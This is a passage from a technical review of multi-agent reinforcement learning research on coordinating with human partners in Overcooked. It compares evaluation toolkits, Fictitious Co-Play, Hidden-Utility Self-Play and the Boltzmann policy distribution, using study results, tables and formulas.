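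Each candidate partner is trained on the game's reward plus a weighted reward for certain events. At most three event weights can be nonzero, and none can exceed 20 in absolute value, which rules out partners that behave very strangely. Including the game's reward discourages sabotage. The toolkit trains each partner with a second agent that receives only the game's reward and becomes an approximate best response to the partner. After removing pairs that could not deliver a soup, the developers had up to 194 candidates per layout.

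Many candidates are near-duplicates, and some that look different still make for the same test. Suppose one partner avoids dishes and another avoids picking up finished soups. With either of them, the agent has to fetch the dish, collect the soup and deliver it. The selection therefore looks at how the best responses differ, not the partners. It describes each best response by a list of event counts, θ, and calculates

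K_ij = θ_i · θ_j  and  BR-Div = det(K),

where BR-Div stands for best-response diversity. For two best responses the determinant is |θ₁|²|θ₂|² − (θ₁·θ₂)². It is zero if both do the same things in the same proportions, and largest, for lists of a given length, if they have no events in common. The toolkit samples many subsets, favouring those with a large determinant, and keeps the best. It then adds earlier, less skilled versions of the chosen partners, for a total of 20 or 30.

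The score, best-response proximity or BR-Prox, is a ratio:

J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner).

If a clumsy partner can reach at most 60 points with anyone and the agent gets 45 with it, the ratio is 0.75. If a skilled partner can reach 200 and the agent gets 100, the ratio is 0.5, though the return is more than twice as high. Average return would hide this difference. The toolkit combines the ratios by averaging only the middle half. This makes the figure more stable but leaves out the worst failures, which Knott and colleagues designed their tests to find.

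The developers divided the test partners into a weaker and a stronger half, and all the methods fell further short of the best response with the stronger half. This result would have been hard to get with clones, because a proxy that plays like an average person at best can't show that agents have trouble keeping up with experts. The developers also found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages hardly separate the methods, since even plain self-play does well there. Kitchens with two-way passing, a one-person corridor or several recipes spread the scores further apart.

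The ZSC-Eval toolkit may itself favour HSP, which trains agents with partners that have event-based preferences. The *ZSC-Eval* paper describes the construction of these partners as analogous to that of its own test partners, and it criticises other evaluations for the same kind of overlap between training and testing.

### Do proxies and people rank agents the same way?

Many Overcooked studies have tested agents with both proxies and people. The table compares five of them. The two most recent are a study by Zhang and colleagues and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* by Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026).

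| Study | People in the study | Layouts tested both ways | Agreement between proxies and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | 5 | Human-aware agent ahead with both, by less with people |
| Yu and colleagues | 60, on five layouts | 3 | Same winner on one layout |
| *ZSC-Eval* | 145 | 2 | Same winner on one layout |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 5 | Same winner on every layout |
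| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | 2 | Same winner overall |

Yu and colleagues' results are the easiest to examine, because they published every score. The next table averages them over the two starting positions.

| Method | Asymmetric Advantages: proxy / people | Coordination Ring: proxy / people | Counter Circuit: proxy / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 243 / 330 | 161 / 183 | 94 / 123 |
| MEP | 248 / 327 | 163 / 188 | 110 / 136 |
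| TrajDiv | 242 / 324 | 146 / 181 | 57 / 109 |
| HSP | 259 / 327 | 160 / 187 | 107 / 157 |

The scores with people are higher throughout, but the conditions differed because participants had practised with the agents and the researchers had slowed the agents to human speed. Only the order within each column is therefore worth comparing. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, the four methods score within eight points of each other with people. Each layout had only 12 participants and their scores varied widely, so the changes of order in these two layouts may be due to chance.

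On Counter Circuit, however, HSP scored three points below MEP with the proxies but 21 points above it with people, about one extra soup per game. In the games with people, HSP agents passed onions across the central table more often than the other agents did, which probably explains their lead. Passing helps only if the partner joins in, and the proxies play this layout badly. Yu and colleagues also tested the agents with a scripted partner that keeps putting onions on the central table. With that partner, HSP averaged 148 and MEP 111.

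*ZSC-Eval* found the same reversal. After seven invalid entries were excluded, 145 participants each played with seven agents on two layouts, in random order. In Counter Circuit, MEP ranked first and HSP third of five methods with the proxies, but their positions were swapped in people's scores.

The study measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse. In Counter Circuit, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.60 for the proxies, 1.00 for the toolkit's own partners and 0.10 for ordinary self-play agents used as test partners. In Coordination Ring it was 0.90 for both the proxies and the toolkit, and 0.70 for self-play agents.

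These correlations are coarse, because with only five methods, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The rankings from the proxies, the toolkit and people all had plain self-play last and the same method fourth. The comparison between the proxies and the toolkit therefore depends on how each ordered the remaining three methods, on two layouts. It supports the toolkit in Counter Circuit, where the clones are known to be weak, and gives no reason to prefer it in Coordination Ring.

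In the 2026 studies, the method that did best with proxies also did best with people. Kang and colleagues trained an agent with partners that lose points for entering certain states and so must find other ways to do the job. Their method came first on all five layouts, both with proxies and with people. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent across many kitchens and partners. It had the highest average return with proxies on the five original layouts and did best with people on the two layouts they tested, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

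But in each case the winner was the researchers' own new method, and Kang and colleagues' lead was large to begin with. In Coordination Ring, separately trained agents using their method earned 316 points together, against 175 for the next best method. A lead that large would show up with almost any reasonable test partner. Proxies are more likely to mislead when methods are close, or when the difference between them depends on something people do but clones rarely do, such as picking up an onion that a partner has left on the table.

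## Fictitious Co-Play: matching human partners without human data

Carroll and colleagues left open whether their human-aware agent did well because its training partner resembled a person, or only because that partner was less predictable than a copy of the agent. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind tested the second explanation by training an agent with a large pool of artificial partners, none based on human games. In games with 114 people, this agent delivered more soups than a human-aware agent did.

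### How the pool of partners is built

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn the game by self-play in separate runs that differ only in the random seed for the network's starting weights. Each run lasts a billion timesteps, with a copy of the agent saved every 10 million. Strouse and colleagues keep three copies (checkpoints) from each run: the untrained agent, the fully trained agent, and the one whose reward is closest to half the final level. This gives a pool of 96 partners.

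In the second stage, a new agent trains with the pool. The program draws a partner at random for each episode, and the partners no longer learn. If σᵢₖ is the copy of agent i at training stage k, the new agent maximises

(1/96) Σᵢ Σₖ J(π, σᵢₖ),

which is its average return over the pool. In other words, it learns a best response to all 96 partners at once.

The seeds represent different conventions. In Coordination Ring, one run may learn to go clockwise and another counterclockwise, because the runs train separately. Checkpoints from each run add different levels of skill. An untrained agent moves at random, while a half-trained one can make soup but wastes a lot of time. The checkpoints require no extra training because every run passes through these stages anyway.

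Freezing the partners forces the new agent to do all the adapting. Suppose half the partners in Coordination Ring go clockwise and half counterclockwise. An agent that always goes clockwise might earn 200 points with the first half and 40 with the second, an average of 120. An agent that watches its partner for a few steps and then follows might earn 180 with both. Self-play never rewards this kind of watching, because the partner always has the same habits as the agent. Watching also requires a memory, which Strouse and colleagues gave all their agents. Yu and colleagues likewise advise that an agent trained this way base its actions on the history of the episode, so that it can infer its partner's intentions.

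The name comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents train against their own past versions. This keeps an agent from repeatedly forgetting how to beat one strategy as it learns to beat another. In FCP, past versions serve as less skilled teammates.

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three other ways of choosing training partners: self-play, population play (in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs), and human-aware training (in which the partner is a clone). All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design, so differences in their scores should come from the partners they trained with.

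### Why the checkpoints matter so much

Strouse and colleagues first tested the agents with three groups of unfamiliar artificial partners: a human proxy, 60 self-play agents of varied design and skill, and five untrained agents. FCP delivered the most soups with every group on every layout. Its lead with the proxy is the most informative result, because any unfair advantage in that test belonged to the human-aware agent, which had trained with a clone built from the other half of the same human games. FCP had the advantage with the other two groups, since it had trained with partners of the same kinds.

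They then removed the checkpoints, so that all 32 partners were fully trained. In two further versions, they varied the partners' networks, giving some no memory or much narrower layers. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 timesteps.

| Test partner | FCP | Without checkpoints | With varied networks | Varied networks, no checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
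| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without checkpoints, the agent's deliveries with the proxy fell by more than half. Varying the networks recovered some of the loss, but gave no improvement when checkpoints were included.

For playing with the proxy, a range of skill in the training pool mattered far more than a large number of conventions from different runs. FCP made 8.4 deliveries when its pool came from 4 runs, 9.1 with 8, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32, 10.4 with 64 and 10.8 with 128. The differences beyond 32 runs are smaller than the variation between repeated trainings of the same agent. Even the smallest pool, with 12 partners at three levels of skill, produced a much better agent than 32 experts did (8.4 deliveries against 4.7).

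The bottom row of the table helps explain this. With an untrained partner, an agent that had trained only with experts delivered about one soup, presumably because it had never needed to do its partner's share. FCP delivered 8.6, about four fifths of its score with the proxy. An untrained partner contributes almost nothing, so FCP must have learned to run most kitchens by itself. That helps with a beginner, but it is a different skill from coordinating with a competent partner who has different habits.

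None of the three test groups isolates that second skill. The proxy is an average player at best, and two thirds of the varied self-play agents were untrained or half-trained. Strouse and colleagues also removed the untrained and half-trained checkpoints together, so it is unclear which kind contributes more to the method's performance.

### Games with 114 people

The participants, all living in the United States, came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people for studies. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each played 20 one-minute episodes of 300 timesteps. They played each of the five layouts four times, each time with a different kind of agent, and the order of layouts and agents was random.

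Everyone therefore played with agents trained by every method, whereas in 2019 each person played with only one kind. This makes it easier to separate the agent's effect from the person's skill, since a good player raises the scores of all the agents. The statistical analysis also included a term for each participant.

People earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out at about 67 soups per person, or 3.4 per game across all the agents.

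FCP teams made significantly more deliveries than teams with the human-aware agent (t = 7.8), the population-play agent (t = 8.2) or the self-play agent (t = 12.3; all p < .001). These t-values depend on the number of games as well as the size of the lead. The 2,280 games were spread over five kinds of agent, including FCP without checkpoints, so each kind played about 456. On that basis, FCP led the human-aware agent by about 0.5 standard deviations of single-game scores and the self-play agent by about 0.8, after allowing for differences between people. These are solid differences, though a person playing one game with each agent could easily see the order reversed.

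On individual layouts, FCP matched or outperformed the other agents. Removing the checkpoints reduced its performance with human partners too (t = 14.4). Participants preferred FCP as a partner, though only narrowly over the human-aware agent (p = .047).

The human-aware agent again beat self-play when paired with people (t = 4.5), which confirms Carroll and colleagues' main finding from 2019 in a new version of the game. But it did not differ significantly from the population-play agent, which trained without human data. Carroll and colleagues had doubted that variety explained their results, partly because training with a population of three agents had not helped. Strouse and colleagues suspect that such a small population lost its diversity, and their population of 32 did significantly better than self-play.

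### Movement and pots

Strouse and colleagues searched the recorded games for clues to why FCP did better. They first measured how often each player moved, reasoning that players who keep bumping into each other move less. FCP moved on 35% of timesteps, and moved more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination, where collisions are impossible. People moved rarely, and agents trained by self-play or population play are not used to partners who stand still, whereas FCP's pool and the human clone both include such behaviour.

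Movement is only an indirect measure of coordination. An agent that makes more soup has to walk more, so some of the difference may reflect FCP's higher score.

The second measure was how evenly players used the pots in two-pot kitchens. It is the difference between the shares of use each pot received, so 0 means equal use and 1 means the player used only one pot. FCP scored 0.11 and people scored 0.14, while all the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

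This fits the failure Carroll and colleagues saw in Asymmetric Advantages, where a self-play agent waited at the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. FCP's partners came from separate runs and probably favoured different pots, so an agent that used only one would have done badly with many of them. But the averages do not show that FCP chose the right pot at the right moment, because an agent that picked pots by tossing a coin would also score close to 0.

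The human-aware agent that Strouse and colleagues trained strongly preferred one pot in Asymmetric Advantages, which is surprising because the 2019 version used both. The two studies measured pot use differently, but the discrepancy is a reason to check how closely the new agent matched the original.

### Was the human-aware agent a fair rival?

The clone used to train the new agent learned from much less human play than its 2019 counterpart. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games of 1,200 timesteps per layout, or 6,000 timesteps. They report this as 12,000, which counts each player's actions separately, and compare it with 18,000 for the 2019 study, which counts each timestep once. Counted per player, the 2019 figure is about 36,000, so the new study had a third as much data. Half of the new data went to the proxy, which left the training clone with the equivalent of two and a half games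 per layout.

The shortage may not have hurt the clones much. They followed the same pattern as in 2019, with weaker play in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also didn't need the rule that made the 2019 clones act at random when stuck. But Strouse and colleagues didn't train a human-aware agent on the larger 2019 dataset, which would have shown whether the shortage mattered.

The agents themselves also differed from those of 2019:

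| | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | The whole kitchen, as a stack of grids | An image of the 7 × 7 tiles around it |
| Memory of earlier timesteps | No | Yes |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Layouts per agent | One | All five |

These changes make it unwise to compare scores across the two studies. Within the 2021 study, the changes applied to every agent, so they gave FCP no direct advantage. Memory probably helped FCP more, though, because an agent that trains with 96 partners can use it to tell them apart, while an agent that always trains with the same clone has only one partner to learn.

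The training schedule may matter more. Carroll and colleagues got the best results when they started with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. Strouse and colleagues don't describe a self-play phase for their human-aware agent. If they left it out, they may have weakened the method.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since the human-aware agent trained with one human-like partner and FCP with 96 artificial ones. A closer test would have used many clones. Knott and colleagues had already found that 20 clones made better training partners than one, at least when they tested the agents with artificial partners. Strouse and colleagues mention this result and say it would be interesting to repeat the test with people.

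Cost was one reason for developing FCP without human data, but in this game the data took little time to collect. A pair of players would need about 100 minutes to play the 25 recorded games at the speed of the user study. FCP needed 32 extra training runs of a billion timesteps each, and each run took at least three days. The comparison could be different in a task where human play is slow, private or dangerous to record.

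### A second comparison with a different winner

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches again, with 80 people, in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. They used the 2019 recordings for Counter Circuit and collected 38 shorter games for a new version of that kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, which has both onions and tomatoes. They also included Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), which follows the same two stages as FCP but rewards the partners in the pool for behaving differently from one another. The table shows average returns with people in one-minute games.

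| Agent | Human data in training | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| MEP | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Human-aware | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |

This time the human-aware agent earned at least twice as much as FCP in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier published results. But MEP, also trained without human data, beat the human-aware agent in Counter Circuit, so the table does not support a general rule that training with human data is better or worse than training with artificial partners.

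FCP may have been unusually weak in this study. Its pool came from 8 runs instead of 32, although in the 2021 tests that reduction lowered deliveries with the proxy by only about 14%. The agents that used artificial partners also trained for 100 million timesteps, compared with 150 million for those that used human data and a billion in 2021. As with the proxy scores, the results seem to depend heavily on how each group trains its agents.

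### What remains of the case for human data

The 2021 experiment shows that an agent can work well with people in these kitchens without training on human play. It also makes variety a more plausible explanation of the 2019 results than Carroll and colleagues thought. Their warning about self-play still holds, because self-play agents did worst with people in this study too.

FCP's success does not show whether it helps for training partners to resemble people. Its pool had more partners and a wider range of skill than the human-aware agent's training did, and either advantage could outweigh a lack of human likeness. To isolate the value of human data, researchers would have to compare two pools of the same size and range of skill, one cloned from people and one not.

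Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 paper, discussed the result in issue 169 of his *Alignment Newsletter*. He distinguished training for the task at hand, such as playing with people, from training for a broader task that includes it, such as playing with all kinds of partners. The broader training worked here, but he pointed out that an FCP agent will not learn the quirks of human play, which a human-aware agent could in theory use to work faster. He also suggested a hybrid, in which an agent trains broadly and then adjusts to the real task. Strouse and colleagues likewise thought that combining varied partners with human-like ones might produce better agents than either alone.

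Human data also played a small part in FCP's development. No FCP agent trained on it, but Strouse and colleagues used scores with artificial test partners, including the human proxy, to decide which agents to try with people. They chose the pool size of 32 from the proxy scores alone, so a developer with no human recordings would have needed another way to choose it.

A more basic limit is that every partner in the pool learned from the game's own reward. Strouse and colleagues warn that the method may produce poor partners for people who have other aims, and Yu and colleagues later showed an FCP agent spoiling the soup of a partner who wanted to cook tomatoes. The user study found that FCP was a better partner than the other agents, but it reports no scores for pairs of people, so it doesn't show whether FCP was as good as a human partner.

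FCP remains a common baseline, including in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), but newer work has exposed clear weaknesses. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* reports that it fails when the map changes even slightly. In *PopGen* (2026), an FCP agent paired with a partner that only filled pots delivered nothing because the agent never started the cooking. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent that beat FCP in games with 73 people, but they created its training partners with FCP's method, using early, middle and late checkpoints from separate seeds, across many kitchens.

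## Hidden-Utility Self-Play: partners with preferences of their own

Yu and colleagues designed a new kitchen to see what happens when a person wants something other than the highest score. They also developed a training method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), in which half of the agent's partners pursue private goals.

### How an agent spoils tomato soup

The Distant Tomato kitchen has two soups, one made with three onions and the other with three tomatoes. Each earns 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps, compared with onion soup's 20, but fetching the tomatoes takes so much extra walking that onion soup is still the faster way to score.

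When Yu and colleagues trained an FCP pool in this kitchen, every partner learned to cook only onion soup, so the final agent did too. If a person who dislikes onions puts two tomatoes in a pot, the agent adds an onion, and the resulting soup is worthless.

A larger pool would not help much, because each new self-play run is likely to settle on onion soup again. Adding earlier checkpoints would not help much either, because a half-trained partner mostly makes the same soup less skillfully.

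### Preference, error and convention

A person can play differently from the agent's training partners because of a convention, an error or a preference. A convention is a choice between methods that work equally well, like going clockwise in Coordination Ring. An error is a poor choice by someone who wants a high score. In Distant Tomato, for example, a newcomer might notice that tomatoes cook faster but overlook the longer walk to get them. A preference is a choice that the person would stick to even after learning that it lowers the score.

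An agent that only tries to score can ignore the reason for its partner's behaviour while it plays, because its best response depends on what the partner does. A pot with two tomatoes needs a third either way. The reason matters more for predicting what the partner will do later, since an error may disappear with practice while a preference should last. It also affects what counts as help. Someone who has misjudged the walk might be glad if the agent steered the team towards onions, but someone who wants tomato soup would not.

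### The hidden-utility game

Yu and colleagues describe such partners with a hidden-utility Markov game, which is the usual kitchen game with one more reward function. The agent, with policy π, maximises the task reward R_t. The partner, with policy σ, maximises a hidden reward R_w that the agent cannot see. If J(π, σ | R) is the expected total of reward R when the two play together, a solution is a pair that satisfies

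J(π, σ | R_t) ≥ J(π′, σ | R_t) for every other agent policy π′,

J(π, σ | R_w) ≥ J(π, σ′ | R_w) for every other partner policy σ′.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. If R_w rewards only putting tomatoes in pots, the partner keeps doing that, and the agent gets the most reward by collecting and delivering the tomato soups.

Yu and colleagues prove a lemma that any fixed human policy is the partner's half of an equilibrium for some hidden reward. The proof starts by giving the agent a best response to the person, which satisfies the first condition for an equilibrium. It then treats this agent as part of the kitchen, as Carroll and colleagues did with their clone. That leaves the single-player problem of finding a reward that makes the person's policy optimal.

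The proof gives the player a bonus for acting unpredictably, with strength α. With this bonus, the optimal player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. This makes it possible to work backwards from the person's choices to a reward. The simplest reward that the construction allows is

R_w(s, a) = α log σ(a | s).

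If a person in some state adds an onion 80% of the time and waits 20% of the time, the rewards for the two actions differ by α log 4, which the exponential converts back into odds of four to one. Every action needs a nonzero probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The lemma shows that hidden rewards can represent any fixed preference or error, but not that a small set of simple rewards will cover what people do. The reward in this formula only restates the person's behaviour, and it can be different in every state. If someone keeps walking into a counter by mistake, the formula represents this as a preference for walking into counters. Without the bonus, the lemma would be trivial, since a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good.

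A companion theorem has the same limitation. It states that, with the right distribution of hidden rewards, training can produce an agent arbitrarily close to the best possible agent for the real human population. The proof rounds every action probability to a multiple of 1/K and finds a reward for each resulting policy. There can be up to (K + 1)^(|S||A|) such policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so nobody could train with them all.

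The lemma also doesn't cover people who adapt, because it assumes a policy that depends only on the current state. Someone who starts with tomatoes and switches to onions after two spoiled soups acts differently in the same state before and after the switch, so no such policy describes them.

### Building the pool of partners

To make the search manageable, Yu and colleagues use only event-based rewards. In the onion-only kitchens, they draw each weight at random from a short list:

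| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Picking up an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
| Picking up a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a finished soup from a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Placing an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own reward | 0, 1 |

The lists allow 216 combinations, and the researchers sample 36 of them. For each sampled combination, they train a partner on the hidden reward together with an agent on the task reward for 10 million timesteps.

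Many of the resulting partners behave alike, since different weights can lead to the same best way to play. The researchers measure the variety in a set of partners S by

ED(S) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ cₖ |nₖ(i) − nₖ(j)|,

where nₖ(i) is the average number of times event k happens in a game with partner i, and cₖ is one divided by the largest such count for any partner. The scaling stops frequent events from dominating the sum. The selection is greedy: it starts with a random partner and keeps adding the one that raises the total most, until it has 18.

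These 18 join another 18 partners trained on the game's own reward, three checkpoints from each of six MEP agents. The final agent plays 100 million timesteps with partners drawn at random from the pool of 36. It has a memory and learns to maximise only the task reward, not to satisfy its partner's preferences. It helps with tomato soup because that earns the most points with a partner who insists on tomatoes.

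The filtering's contribution is less clear. With cloned proxies in Counter Circuit, keeping all 36 biased partners lowered the average return from 107 to 84, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the duplicates. But when they also removed the MEP partners, the return was 97, even though the pool still contained all the duplicates.

HSP needs no human recordings, but it needs a designer who can guess what people might care about. In Distant Tomato, the possible weights were 0, 10 and 20 for picking up a tomato and −5, 0 and 5 for picking up an onion, which tilted the search towards partners who preferred tomatoes. In the final stage of training in this kitchen, the agent also earned an extra 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot was partly filled with tomatoes and the partner wasn't already carrying one. Yu and colleagues describe these extra rewards as part of the training for all the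 methods, but an agent whose partners hardly ever start a tomato soup has little chance to earn them.

### Scores with scripted partners

The test partners are simple scripted programs with strong habits. One kind only puts an ingredient in pots. Another alternates between filling pots and delivering, and a third keeps leaving onions or dishes on the counters. When a program cannot do its job, it walks to a random empty tile. The table shows the average returns.

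| Layout | Partner's habit | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onions in pots | 334.8 | 330.5 | 323.6 | 376.8 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Onions in pots, and deliveries | 297.7 | 298.5 | 290.0 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Onions on counters | 109.1 | 124.0 | 116.9 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Dishes on counters | 94.4 | 100.2 | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
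| Counter Circuit | Dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomatoes in pots, and deliveries | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | Tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Tomatoes in pots, and deliveries | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

In Distant Tomato, HSP delivered about 14 soups per game with the partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, while the other agents delivered about one. HSP's lead is much smaller in most other rows. In three of them, HSP scores within five points of the best other method, and in two of those it is slightly behind.

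Yu and colleagues checked that the scripted partners were not copies of the training partners. They measured the distance between partners by how often each event happened in their games. The scripts in Distant Tomato were on average 1.90 away from the nearest other partner, compared with 0.70 for the biased partners in HSP's pool. The scripts are still the kind of partner that HSP prepares for, because each one repeats one or two events from the designers' list.

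### Scores with people

The 60 volunteers were split evenly among five layouts. They first played freely, and on most layouts they preferred HSP. Each then played 24 games with instructions to score as high as possible, six with each of the four agents, three from each starting position.

The fifth layout, Many Orders, has three pots and accepts onion soup, tomato soup, and a soup of one onion and two tomatoes. The table shows the results for the two layouts with tomatoes.

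| | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: return in all games | 335.9 | 327.9 | 321.6 | 318.8 |
| Distant Tomato: return when the person preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| Distant Tomato: wrong additions to tomato pots | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Distant Tomato: correct additions to tomato pots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Many Orders: return | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |
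| Many Orders: soups the agent took from the middle pot | 1.93 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 5.64 |

In Distant Tomato, HSP was the only agent that added tomatoes to pots already containing them, and it spoiled such pots about half as often as the others. Yet its average return over all games was the lowest of the four. With 12 people and standard deviations of about 60 to 80 points, the differences in return may be due to chance, but HSP did not show the huge lead it had with the scripted partner.

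The instructions probably explain much of this. People trying to score will tend to cook onions, and those who begin with tomatoes may give up after a few spoiled soups. Yu and colleagues point out that people told to score high may just adapt to the agent. Helping someone cook tomatoes can lower the return if that person would otherwise have switched to the faster soup. The return is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent serves a preference, and the placement counts are better evidence.

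HSP's lead in Many Orders is large, at about 60 points, but it may have little to do with preferences. The other agents mostly left the middle pot alone, even when the person tried to use it, while HSP emptied it regularly. Their neglect of the pot resembles what Carroll and colleagues saw in Asymmetric Advantages, where self-play agents used only one of two pots. Partners with unusual goals probably led HSP into more varied situations, including ones where the middle pot was worth using.

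People have less to disagree about in the onion-only kitchens, where HSP had a clear lead only in Counter Circuit. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that all five original kitchens have a single fixed recipe, so an agent only has to work out where its partner is going. Its own tests use a version of Counter Circuit with three recipes, each with both onions and tomatoes. The agent has to infer the partner's recipe from what is in the pot and which dispenser the partner visits.

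### The Boltzmann policy distribution

HSP models a person as good at pursuing an unusual goal. The other common approach assumes that the goal is known and the person pursues it imperfectly. Its standard form is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a whole sequence of actions is proportional to exp(β × return). A large β describes a nearly perfect player, and β = 0 describes one who acts at random.

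Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that Boltzmann rationality gets human error wrong because it treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day because past choices don't affect its predictions.

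Their alternative applies the same formula to policies:

p(σ) ∝ exp(β J(σ)),

where J(σ) is the expected return of policy σ. The person has one policy, probably a good one, and keeps to it. Each action the person takes then tells the model more about which policy it is.

A simplified example with two routes, A and B, shows how much a person's past choices can change the prediction of their next one. Suppose a quarter of people habitually take A, three quarters habitually take B, and everyone follows their habit on 90% of days. The chance that a stranger takes A is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the stranger takes A four days in a row, the odds that they have the A habit are more than 2,000 to one, and the chance that they take A on day five is about 0.90.

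Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a single network that takes the game state and 1,000 random numbers as input. Each set of numbers makes the network play differently, and training rewards both high returns and variety among these ways of playing. To predict a person, they sample 50,000 policies from the network, record a game with each, and train a second network to predict the next action from the game so far, all without using human games.

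They tested the predictions on the 2019 human games in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing, while the policy distribution did nearly as well as a clone trained on human games. However, people stand still on most timesteps, so a model can do well by predicting "stay" with high probability. This is why even a version with no information about the reward appeared to rival cloning. When the "stay" actions were removed, that version did badly. The policy distribution still did better than Boltzmann rationality, but was slightly less accurate than cloning.

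Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents with partners drawn from the distribution. Paired with a cloned proxy, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner on all three layouts, and nearly as high as the human-aware agent. Giving them a memory made little difference, even though the point of the model is that past actions reveal a person's habits. The researchers suspect that agents with memory were harder to train. They did not test any of the agents with people.

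### What each model assumes about mistakes

The two models differ in how often an agent would train with a partner whose habits lower the team's return. In the policy distribution, a policy that scores Δ points below the best one is exp(−βΔ) times as likely. If β were 0.05, a cook who lost 40 points by insisting on tomatoes would be about a seventh as likely as a perfect onion cook. One who lost 200 points by covering the counters with dishes would be about 22,000 times less likely, and an agent might never meet such a partner in training. HSP does not account for how much return a habit loses. If the random weights produce a partner like this and the filter keeps it, the agent meets it as often as any other partner in the pool.

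HSP covers strong preferences but doesn't estimate how common they are, so an agent may train largely with partners unlike any real person. The policy distribution does assign probabilities, but their accuracy depends on the assumption that people are nearly optimal for a known reward. It is therefore better at modeling consistent errors and conventions, such as always taking the longer route, than at modeling a person with a different goal.

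Both models assume that a person keeps one policy throughout the game, so they cannot distinguish mistakes that the person will correct with practice from lasting preferences.

### Later tests

Partners with private rewards have since become common in tests as well as in training. *ZSC-Eval* gives its test partners such rewards, and *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) does the same in a modified kitchen, where one partner may get extra reward for boiling rice and another for washing dishes.

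In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested HSP on five layouts with unseen partners that had preferences of their own. HSP's average return was 56.2, compared with 41.8 for MEP, so training with varied preferences helped with new preferences. But on average HSP earned only 44% of what the best response to each partner earned.

The shortfall seems to come partly from how HSP trains its final agent, not only from the choice of partners. A single agent trained by reinforcement learning with the whole pool apparently fails to learn much of what the best responses to individual partners learned. Wang and colleagues trained a network, CooT, to imitate the best responses to 36 partners from HSP's own pool, using the last five games with a partner as a guide to that partner's habits. CooT averaged 68.8. In Bothway Coordination, where ingredients pass in both directions, even an imitator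 with no memory scored 99.0, against 55.0 for HSP.

HSP did worse with people in a study by Wang and colleagues, in which 36 participants played Coordination Ring for eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. The average returns were 63.5 for CooT, 53.0 for MEP, 51.0 for the plain imitator and 40.5 for HSP. CooT had an advantage because it could use the earlier rounds to adapt, but that doesn't explain why HSP came last. In the human study by *ZSC-Eval*, HSP was third of five methods on this layout. Agreeing on a direction is a matter of convention, so a pool built around preferences may not help much there.

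*ZSC-Eval* also compared the methods in a simulated football game, again with test partners that had private rewards. HSP reached 80% of the best response, FCP and MEP 78%, and TrajDiv 81%, with heavily overlapping margins of error. HSP's advantage in the tomato kitchens may therefore depend on a partner's preference making the agent's usual play useless in that task.

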